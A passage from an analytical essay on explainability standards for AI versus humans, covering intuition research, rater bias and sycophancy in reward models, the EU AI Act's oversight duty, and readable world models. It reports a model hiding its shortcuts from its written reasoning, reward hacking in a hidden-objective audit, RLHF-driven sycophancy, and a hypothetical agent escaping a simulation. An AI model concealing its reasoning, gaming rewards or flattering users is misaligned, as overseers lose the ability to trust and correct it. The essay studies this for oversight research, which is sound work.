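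Zerilli accepts that engineers need design explanations to prevent malfunctions and improve a system. He defends brief explanations only for judging whether a particular decision was justified. A defender of equal standards could add that crash investigators would examine a human pilot's instruments, training and health as well as the pilot's reasons. On this view, the depth of an explanation should depend on its purpose, for both people and machines.

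Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that human behavior sometimes needs a design explanation. When someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, the disorder explains it better than any belief or desire. But researchers often can't provide such an explanation for a person's behavior, and more often can for a machine's. Günther and Kasirzadeh think that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. They also think that engineers are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than anyone is for another person's, because they can change an algorithm much more easily than a brain. They treat the stricter standard as a default that other considerations could override if applying it would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use.

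This reply has become stronger since 2022, because researchers can now describe many individual neurons and test which ones affect an answer. As design explanations become easier to produce, developers have less excuse for not looking for them. A rejected loan applicant would still need a shorter explanation, but the developer can supply both kinds.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no reasons that people could read. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of the features that decides its answer might be

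x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. The network might be accurate, but nobody could express this feature as a belief about dogs. A second program could translate it into ordinary words, but nobody could check whether the translation was faithful.

Zerilli can answer that an explanation doesn't need to match the network's parts. If "it looks for fur and four legs" predicts the network's answers, people can use that explanation without being able to read the formula. If no brief explanation predicts the answers, he agrees that people need a deeper one. His answer is more persuasive now that language models give reasons in ordinary words, because Mayne and colleagues found that these reasons help others predict the models' answers. Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main job also suggests that unreadable features may be less common than Günther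 and Kasirzadeh's example implies. But Mayne and colleagues also found that some explanations misled every predictor. A fluent but false explanation is harder to notice than the unreadable dog formula because it looks just like a true one.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters accepts that people often give false reasons for their decisions, but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next, a process philosophers call mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter says they rejected a candidate for lack of experience. If they then hire someone with no experience, colleagues will accuse them of inconsistency. To avoid this, the recruiter may start to treat experience as decisive, even if it had little to do with the first rejection.

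Follow-up studies of choice blindness provide some evidence that a confabulated reason can be a good guide to someone's later decisions. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements, then told some of them that they had supported the opposite position, and many didn't notice. They still held their changed opinions a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

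Peters contrasts this with programs such as LIME, which make small changes to a system's input, record how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. If a system diagnoses flu rather than food poisoning, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as the reasons. LIME has no effect on the system it describes, so a false explanation stays false until a person corrects it. Peters adds that making the complex system match the simple model would defeat the purpose of having the complex one.

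Self-regulation may be less reliable than Peters supposes. Because people are seldom accused of inconsistency, he infers that they mostly live up to their stated reasons. But Norvig's loan applicant sees only one of the bank's decisions, so they couldn't make such an accusation. A recruiter might also apply the stated rule about experience faithfully and still favour applicants with a familiar accent. Self-regulation also comes too late for the first applicant, who still doesn't know why they were rejected. Strandberg's participants became consistent only by adopting an opinion they didn't originally hold.

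Peters also notes that much expert intuition began as explicit rules. A doctor may have learned a rule in training, applied it until it became a habit, and then forgotten the reason for it. This history gives some grounds for trusting an expert who can't explain a decision, and a network that finds its own correlations in data lacks it. Peters acknowledges, though, that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

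The contrast with LIME is weaker for language models, because the same network makes the decision and explains it. A reason the model states can also influence its later answers, but only within the same conversation unless someone copies the reason into the next one. Models don't always follow their stated reasons. GPT-5.2, for example, broke its own principle about swerving.

Developers can also train a model to explain itself more accurately. Guo and colleagues produced explanations that tracked changes in the model's behaviour, whereas Peters's recruiter changes their behaviour to fit an explanation. A loan applicant may want the bank's system to follow a stated rule that they can challenge. But an overseer looking for hidden influences needs explanations that track behaviour, because a system could follow every stated rule and still respond to factors missing from its explanations.

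### Hidden processes that people know less well

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that equal standards follow, because two decision-makers can be equally opaque but hide very different things. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change fast, learn from different data and have different goals. Hill notes that some researchers fear an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. A more practical worry is that people will go on discriminating in familiar ways, while AI systems will discriminate in new, hidden ways. If the systems also give plausible reasons, the discrimination will be harder to notice.

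Hill doesn't think machines need a stricter standard just because they are machines. If there were only one kind of AI, and people had watched it change slowly over a long time and could predict it as well as they predict one another, the same standard might be enough. If some humans were as varied and fast-changing as AI, and perhaps as indifferent to other people's welfare, nobody should let them make important decisions.

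A simple calculation shows why unfamiliarity matters. Suppose long experience shows that human officials make a seriously harmful decision in 1 case out of 1,000. Testers think that a new AI system's rate is probably 1 in 100,000, but see a 5% chance that some undetected process makes it 1 in 10. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

This risk is 1 in 200, five times the human rate, even though the AI is probably a hundred times safer than a person. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the testers have missed something, so evidence about the system's hidden processes could be very valuable. A bad decision does the same harm whoever makes it, but its probability depends on who is deciding. The explanation a decision needs depends on both the harm and its probability, so the fourth premise needs amending.

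People's hidden processes are not especially safe, though. Zerilli and colleagues point out that some officials can send armies to war, and that a prejudice does more damage when many officials share it. An AI system can also be more stable than a person, since its owners can leave it unchanged. Enough testing might reduce the 5% without any explanation. Hill's reply is therefore a good argument for demanding more assurance from AI. Transparency is only one way to provide that assurance, but it is important because testers can't try every situation in which the system will be used.

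Recent models strengthen Hill's case. Zerilli assumed that people could take a system's stated reasons to be sincere because such systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That assumption is no longer safe. The model whose reasoning Google accidentally penalised omitted more of its shortcuts from that reasoning, which made it misleading whether or not there was a deceptive motive.

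The Google result also bears on an argument about punishment. Critics say machines need closer scrutiny because, unlike officials, they can't lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines don't need incentives to behave well because nobody can give them incentives to behave badly. But training can give a model an incentive to behave badly if it rewards the model for hiding what it does.

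### Reasons from institutions

Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that it is a mistake to compare AI with individual minds. A judge may be unable to explain their own thinking, but legal norms and checks by other people can make up for the weaknesses of one person's reasoning. Maclure relies on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires people who hold public power to justify its use in terms that those subject to it could reasonably accept. Maclure concludes that AI should not make high-stakes decisions unless it meets a threshold of explainability.

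*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out that clients often follow a solicitor's advice without hearing everything that went into it. They can do so because the solicitor has to meet professional standards and justify the advice if asked. Other people can also sometimes explain a decision that the person who made it can't. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of social norms makes human decisions more intelligible than those of AI. For example, someone who knows the habits of a profession may understand why one of its members acted as they did.

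Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions correct as much as Maclure believes. Rights of appeal are often narrow, and a review of legal research found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways. Groups may also accept poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added that they had to make copies, which gave no reason for going first. This experiment is limited evidence about courts. Zerilli and colleagues argue more convincingly that if a committee is more transparent than one machine, it is also more transparent than one person, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

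Institutions can also vouch for AI. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) argues that public reason requires a justification for using a system for a particular job, not an account of how it works. A regulator could justify the use of a lower-risk medical tool by testing its safety and accuracy. This is a good argument for allowing the tool, but a patient harmed by it would also want to know what went wrong in their own case, which its average accuracy wouldn't explain.

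Language models can help here, because a doctor can ask one for a reason and check whether it is good. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which makes the act right. They argue that programs which explain decisions afterwards are presented as giving motivating reasons but provide at most normative ones. A normative reason may be enough for a single treatment. If a model's stated reason is that two drugs interact dangerously, the doctor can confirm the interaction without knowing whether it led the model to its answer.

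But good reasons for individual decisions can hide a bad pattern. A model might cite a real weakness in every application it rejects, yet overlook the same weakness in applicants from a favoured group. An institution that only checked the reasons would miss this, so it would also need Norvig's audit of many decisions. Fluent models therefore weaken Maclure's case for excluding AI that nobody can fully explain only where an institution carries out these checks.

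The debate remains open. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, who disagree about equal standards, have since edited *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Nyholm. It includes chapters by Emily Sullivan and David Danks on whether AI decisions need explanations at all.

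### From decisions about people to a world model

The case for equal standards depends on this debate being about decisions that affect individuals. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish practical reason, which justifies actions, from theoretical reason, which justifies beliefs, and they defend brief explanations only for actions. Ruthenis's world model takes no actions and consists only of claims about how things are. Scientists ask for the data and the method before they accept a surprising claim, even if a colleague can defend it in two or three sentences. So the human practice that best fits a world model is already stricter than the one for loans and parole.

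Two of the objections to equal standards have little force for a world model without an agent. Such a model can't commit itself to a reason, so Peters's contrast doesn't apply. People also have no right to reasons from it, as they do from a court. Both objections would apply if an official used the model to decide someone's case.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about faults applies fully here, as one of Zerilli's own examples shows. A medical system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The pattern was a good guide to who would recover under existing treatment, but a hospital that relied on it to plan less treatment for asthmatics would put them in danger. To plan, people therefore need to know what would happen if they changed something, as well as what a world model represents as true. Even a complete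 account of the network might not have revealed the problem, because the missing fact was about hospitals. *Accuracy is not all you need!* makes the related point that people use explanations of decision systems to make sure they change the right thing.

Hill's argument also carries over, and with more force, because people will have no experience of how the model's unfamiliar concepts go wrong.

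Even the case for holding AI and people to equal standards doesn't support stopping at the human level here. Zerilli and colleagues want strict scrutiny wherever the stakes are high, and they are high for Ruthenis's model, which is meant to help humanity survive advanced AI. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a double standard would probably be justified for AI that was much more accurate and less biased than people, and Ruthenis's model is supposed to contain far more knowledge than people have.

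Zerilli and colleagues are still right that more detail isn't always better. A list of every neuron's activity could bury the one assumption that matters. A stricter standard should therefore ask for more only where better understanding would help people find or correct an important error. In the notation used earlier, it would add a margin m to the human level:

a(d, k) ≥ h(d, k) + m(d, k)

The margin could be zero for stating what the model represents about bicycles, and large for tracing its predictions about an untested drug. Studying human minds can help measure h, but m depends on how people intend to use the model and how much damage a hidden mistake could cause.

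## When unexplained human judgment deserves trust in overseeing AI

Whatever margin people add to the human-level standard, someone has to judge whether an AI system meets it. That person will rely partly on impressions they can't explain, such as a feeling that a model is hiding something. The argument for the standard started from people's trust in such impressions from doctors and witnesses. Psychologists have studied when this trust is justified, and the conditions they agree on don't require the person to be able to explain the impression.

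### Firefighters, nurses and stock-pickers

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts with excellent intuitions. After several years of trying to work out where they differed, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed most of the time.

Klein had found that fire commanders usually consider only one plan. They imagine carrying it out and change it only if they foresee a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. By asking about particular cases, the researchers identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then taught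 the signs to new nurses, much as Biederman and Shiffrar taught novices to sex chicks.

Kahneman's formative experience was in the Israeli army, where as a young psychologist he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

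Kahneman and Klein explain both cases by treating intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings to mind something the person has learned. This requires a regular environment with reliable cues, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A burning building often gives signs before it collapses, and commanders soon find out whether they read them correctly. Stock-picking doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either, and Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

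Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. He was usually right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

People can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. They tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. Skill in one task may also give them false confidence in a related one. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A good reputation is therefore evidence of skill only in the tasks on which someone earned it.

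### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000, mainly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 (46%), there was no difference in 65 (48%), and the clinicians did better in 8 (6%).

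Most of these tasks had only weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. The formulas' main advantages were that they could detect weak cues and apply them consistently. The studies contain no clear case in which clinicians missed a highly reliable cue that a formula used, and Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that clinicians are incompetent.

A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. Twenty-nine clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients with known diagnoses was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula for each clinician that predicted their judgments from a patient's 11 test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It was derived only from the clinician's judgments, but it always gave the same result for the same scores, while the clinician could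 judge them differently on different days.

### Moral judgments without reasons

Overseers also have to judge whether an AI's answer is cruel or its advice wrong, and often no later outcome could prove them right. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argued in 2000 that people may hold such judgments without reasons. They told 31 students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, an interviewer pointed out that no harm was done. The share who said the act was acceptable rose from 20% to 32%. Many of the others eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from a quick feeling, with reasons added later.

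Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had reasons that the interview discouraged them from giving. When they asked 24 students how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, the average answer was 25 out of 100. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the act, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the act would do no harm. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, who all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

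In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted students as truly dumbfounded if they believed that the act was harmless and that harmless acts aren't wrong, yet still disapproved of it after someone pointed out the conflict. Only 1 of 53 students met this definition.

This objection is strong against the claim that people commonly have no reasons, but weaker against Haidt's claim about what causes the judgment. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. A student could then sincerely cite a harm that had not caused their disapproval, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students cited their mothers' choice of detergent. Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund also reported an experiment, quoted on the teaching page *Moral Dumbfounding*, in which a distracting task left people dumbfounded more often but did not change their judgments.

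Pressing an overseer for reasons may change what they say without changing what they think. They may have noticed something real even if they give up every stated reason, or have noticed nothing despite giving a fluent one. In either case, without outcomes to learn from, they don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuitive judgment.

### Raters, safety researchers and officials

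Most people who directly influence an AI's behaviour are raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They get plenty of practice, and when the prompt asks for a sum or a short program, their employer could tell them at once whether they chose correctly. Raters can develop real skill at judging these answers. But they may never find out whether they chose the better advice on a divorce or the better summary of a long report, so practice on such prompts can make them more confident without making them more skilled.

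Recent studies suggest that many rater preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better, but only 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated in one dataset and about a third in another. Because the prompts were not identical, some of these differences may have been reasonable.

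Agreement between raters also varies. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), agreement among seven raters ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the pair of answers, though the researchers had mostly picked pairs on which AI judges disagreed. Low agreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake, because raters may read an ambiguous prompt differently or hold different values (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). Raters who agree can still be wrong if they share a bias.

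Safety researchers who judge whether a model seems honest are in a harder position. Reliable cues may exist, but a cue that worked on one model can fail on another that was trained differently. Researchers also rarely learn whether they were right unless someone has built a model with a known secret. The feedback may even resemble the typhoid doctor's. If developers keep training a model until it seems honest to the researchers, it will seem honest whether or not it is. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect, because the model mentioned fewer shortcuts but kept using them.

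Officials who decide whether to release a model most resemble the political forecasters. They make few of these decisions, each about a different system, and harm may take months to appear. When they block a release, they usually don't learn whether it would have been safe. Experience may make them better at running reviews and more confident in their verdicts without making those verdicts more accurate.

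### How a shared bias enters training

Developers use raters' choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, r. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), they often fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the equation that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Researchers look for the scores that best fit the raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The equation used to fit the scores has no term for why a rater chose an answer, so a choice based on prejudice affects the scores in the same way as one based on insight.

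Suppose a user insists that antibiotics will cure their cold. Answer A corrects the user, and answer B agrees. If raters cared only about accuracy, A would score one point higher than B, and they would choose it 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. If they also like answers that agree with the user, and this adds 1.5 points to B, then A scores 0.5 points lower than B and they choose it only 38% of the time. The reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce this error.

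A reward model, like one of Goldberg's formulas, is a statistical imitation of human judges that can be more consistent than they are. If raters sometimes choose carelessly, their choices move towards 50–50, which narrows the gap between two scores without reversing it. But a preference that most raters share doesn't average out, and the reward model applies it even where an individual rater would have resisted it.

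Raters do seem to share a taste for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if, among the answers the model already tends to give,

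average r(answers that agree) > average r(answers that don't)

In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they considered. They also derived the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement. This works without raters explaining their judgments, but someone must first identify the bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists another known bias, that longer answers look more helpful.

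### Deferring to AI advice

Overseers increasingly have AI systems to help them, which creates a further risk of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define this as people's tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much. They cite studies of it in medicine, recruitment, national security and public administration, and describe it as hard to combat because it has technical, psychological and social causes. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

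Deferring to the AI also weakens the conditions for developing skill, because an overseer who nearly always accepts its recommendation gets little practice at judging cases. The European Parliament made a similar point while the EU was drafting its AI law, warning that people could miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

Flattery makes this worse. Suppose a safety researcher tells an AI assistant that a model seems honest and asks for the assistant's opinion. If training on human ratings has made the assistant tend to agree with users, it will probably endorse the researcher's impression and supply reasons for it. The researcher will feel more confident without having learned anything new. They could reduce the risk by asking for the assistant's assessment before giving their own, but they might then defer to it.

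### What can stand in for an explanation

People who can't explain their judgment can still earn trust, most directly through a scored track record. Kahneman could have learned to distrust his interviews this way. But a track record requires many similar decisions with known outcomes, so it is little help in judging the risk of rare failures. Suppose an official has approved ten releases and none has caused a disaster. If the true risk were 26% per release, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten releases in a row without a disaster (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the official would need about 30,000 releases without a disaster.

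Blind tests with known answers can make a rare failure common enough to study. Testers could mix models trained to deceive with ordinary ones and ask researchers to tell them apart. But warnings that are reliable in such a test can be unreliable where dishonest models are rarer. Suppose half the models in the test are dishonest, and a researcher catches 90% of them and wrongly suspects 10% of the honest ones. Nine out of ten warnings are then correct. If only 1 in 1,000 models in real use is dishonest, the same error rates would make fewer than 1 in 100 warnings correct. The researcher can still use such warnings to decide which models to investigate, but they aren't enough to conclude that a model is dishonest. Testers also can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

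Second opinions help to the extent that reviewers make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that nobody with their training would notice, about 5.3% will get past both, and adding similar reviewers cannot bring the figure below 5%. Reviewers should therefore work separately and come from different backgrounds. Using several AI judges may help less than it seems to, since those in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

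Appeals work when the person harmed knows about the decision and someone can still reverse it. A rejected loan applicant may be able to appeal, but a user who was told a flattering falsehood usually won't know there is anything to appeal. After a catastrophic failure, an appeal comes too late to undo the harm.

Liability can influence people before anything goes wrong. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because they faced direct personal risks. People in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as structural engineers, tend to know when to consult someone else. A company that would have to pay for rare accidents also has a reason to look for them. But liability provides no guidance on what to look for, and the incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company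 could pay.

Blind tests and independent reviewers are therefore the most useful substitutes for failures that are rare but familiar. None of the five can show that an overseer's intuition is reliable for unprecedented failures, though Klein's premortem may help a team think of more of them. Before carrying out a plan, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. This brings out doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed itself, but only about dangers that somebody on the team can imagine. So overseers most need an account of how the system works when a failure would be both new and severe, because they can't fall back on experience.

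### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act relies on human judgment to limit the risks of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

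- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires that at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

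None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. For some of these products, the Commission may limit the duty where other EU law protects people at least as well. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

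Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough. Article 14 gives the system's provider the duty to support this awareness, but the bias also depends on the workplace where people use the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but doesn't mention the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer deferred too much requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

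A more basic problem is that an overseer who knows about automation bias still can't tell by introspection whether it influenced a particular approval, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers couldn't detect the effect of position on their choices. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could also require organisations to mix cases with known errors into overseers' ordinary work and record how many of the errors they catch.

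## Which safety purposes the standard would serve

How well overseers need to understand an AI's world model depends on their purpose. They can ignore most of the model when looking for one suspected mistake, but they need to consider all of it to safely rule out a hidden aim. Each task also needs a different mix of the five kinds of understanding, so the human level of self-understanding may be enough for one task and far too low for another.

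| Purpose | Understanding it mainly needs | Whether the human level supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting new knowledge | Stating and checking | Mostly, for results that people can test |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Tracing | For openly weighed factors, but not for unnoticed influences |
| Finding a specific false belief | Stating and checking | Usually |
| Ruling out hidden aims or agents | Tracing and breaking into parts, throughout the model | No |
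| Correcting what they find | Breaking into parts, checking and correcting | Only in part |

### Extracting new knowledge

Ruthenis mainly wants the world model for the knowledge it contains, such as a method for enhancing adult intelligence. To extract such a method, readers have to state it and check that it works, but they don't have to trace how the model arrived at it. Similarly, mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

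The critic who doubted that people can read their own world models agreed that human-level understanding of a superhuman model would provide a lot of new knowledge. But Ruthenis wants a tool powerful enough to get humanity out of danger, so the critic thought the tool should be able to compete with AI built in the usual way. The critic guessed "wildly", and "with huge uncertainty", that if people understood a world model from "GPT-10" only as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6. Neither model existed at the time, when OpenAI's newest generation was GPT-5.

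The critic called this loss an alignment tax, meaning the performance developers give up for safety. If each generation used ten times the computing power of the last, a four-generation tax would cancel the benefit of a 10,000-fold increase. The critic didn't explain why the tax would be four generations.

The chess study provides some evidence that the tax is real. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's concepts still missed its move in more than half of the new puzzles. But a chess player has to apply a skill at every move, whereas a chemist can make a drug without the skill needed to discover it. The tax is therefore probably small for results that people can check and use by themselves, and large for work that requires thousands of quick judgments. Ruthenis's examples are mostly results that people can check and use, so the critic's comparison with ordinary AI is less damaging than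 it looks. The comparison matters more if an unreadable AI could supply the same results sooner, because developers would have little reason to wait for a readable one.

The critic's point that science accumulates only through steps people can explain to one another also bears on how large the tax might be. Textbooks leave out opaque steps, such as those that depend on research taste, so they are a poor sample of how scientists think.

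The critic added that AI systems may also have to explain their steps to one another to build on them. If so, at least other AIs could read their work, and researchers would do better to build AIs that can explain it to people. This is a reasonable alternative for extracting knowledge, because people can test a result even if the explanation of how the AI found it is false. It is much less reassuring for the other purposes, which depend on a faithful explanation.

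Research taste is also a problem for Ruthenis's picture of an operator who picks concepts, combines them and presses "run". Ruthenis points out that people don't store every idea they could have. Nobody keeps a triangular light bulb in mind, but anyone can put one together on request, and inventions might work the same way. However, there are far too many combinations to try, and choosing the promising ones takes research taste. If the operator can't read the model's taste, they have to rely on human taste in a field that no human has studied.

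Another commenter thought human labour would be the obstacle, because computing power grows much faster than the number of people who can read a model. Ruthenis answered that everything except the final reading would be automatic, and that language models could help with the reading. That would save a lot of labour, but the readers would then depend on a second AI and have to check its summaries too.

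### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A delivery company's AI may represent a certain road as likely to flood tonight. An engineer who reads this can infer that the system forecasts a delay, but not whether it will wait, take another road or drive through the water. That choice depends on the system's aims, which determine how it weighs a late parcel against a damaged van.

One commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 argument for reading world models objected that two agents can have the same concepts and behave very differently because they want different things. Ruthenis agreed that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to produce paperclips, but planned to use the readable model as a foundation for a new agent whose aims people would choose. This answers the objection for a system built that way, but it doesn't help anyone predict an existing agent. Ruthenis expected an agent's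 aims to be harder to read than its world model, because nothing would push the agent to store them in one consistent format.

Even if we knew a system's aims, an account at the human level would cover the features that the system openly compares but omit influences like the position of the stockings. Such omissions are most dangerous in new situations, where an influence that made no difference in testing may start to matter.

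### Finding a specific false belief

Suppose a hospital uses a world model to plan its supplies, and a pharmacist suspects that the model treats a certain vaccine as safe at room temperature when it needs refrigeration. To check, the pharmacist needs to find what the model represents about the vaccine and compare it with the facts, and the check depends mostly on that comparison. People can usually say what they believe about such a matter, so the human level of self-understanding is about right here.

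A model may contain several versions of the same concept and give them different weights. The pharmacist might find a correct record of the vaccine while the model plans with an incorrect one. People have the same problem. Someone who knows the power is out may still reach for the light switch. To be sure they have found the belief the plan relies on, readers have to change it and see whether the plan changes, as researchers did with the Othello boards.

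Somebody also has to suspect the mistake first. Otherwise, the pharmacist has to search the whole model instead of making a quick check.

### Ruling out hidden aims and agents

People can't rule out hidden motives in themselves by introspection. Overseers who understood an AI's aims only as well as people understand their own could sincerely but wrongly report that it had no harmful ones.

Researchers can sometimes find a hidden aim when they know that there may be one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to investigate the model for worrying behaviour. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data worked out the hidden aim, while a team that could only talk to the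 model did not. This is encouraging evidence that partial understanding can expose a hidden aim, but a team that finds none can't tell whether the model has one.

Ruthenis hopes to avoid the problem by building a world model without aims. The model would still have to describe people, who do have aims, because predicting a market or an election requires predicting people. A commenter worried that a clever person, simulated accurately enough, might suspect they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. The commenter thought readability would probably help people notice this, but that anything close to a guarantee would require solving the alignment problem again.

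Ruthenis lists this among the main failures to prevent, and gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that security can contain an agent. If an agent inside a sealed box can send out only machine-checked proofs, people outside can treat the whole box as a source of proofs. The second is that a good world model would mostly reason about people in summary, as a mathematician sums an infinite series without adding up every term, and an agent that the model never simulates in detail can't plot an escape.

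These are arguments about design, and readers would still have to confirm that the finished model was built that way. Ruthenis concedes that this might be unsafe, because if a hostile agent had already formed inside the model, it might have shaped what readers see in order to manipulate them. Readability helps them check the model only if something else has already made such an agent unlikely.

### Correcting what they find

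Engineers who find a false belief or a bad aim in an AI system have to change it everywhere it has an effect, so they need to know its parts and what depends on them. In 2023 Ruthenis expected advanced systems to make this easier because they would have to update their own world models as they learned. They should therefore contain functions for adding a concept, removing one or passing a change on to related facts, which engineers could find and use.

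Today's models provide little support for this, as the edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome showed. People carry such changes over to related beliefs much more easily, so for simple facts the human level is a demanding standard that current tools don't meet.

Human self-understanding isn't a demanding enough standard for aims or prejudices, because people who know they are biased often can't tell whether the bias affected a particular decision. Engineers have the advantage that they can test a corrected network on thousands of cases, but those tests can confirm the correction only in situations like the ones they tried.

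### From one reading to a hundred

Accuracy that is good enough for one reading can be hopeless for a whole model. Suppose readers interpret each item in a world model correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that they read 100 items without a mistake is

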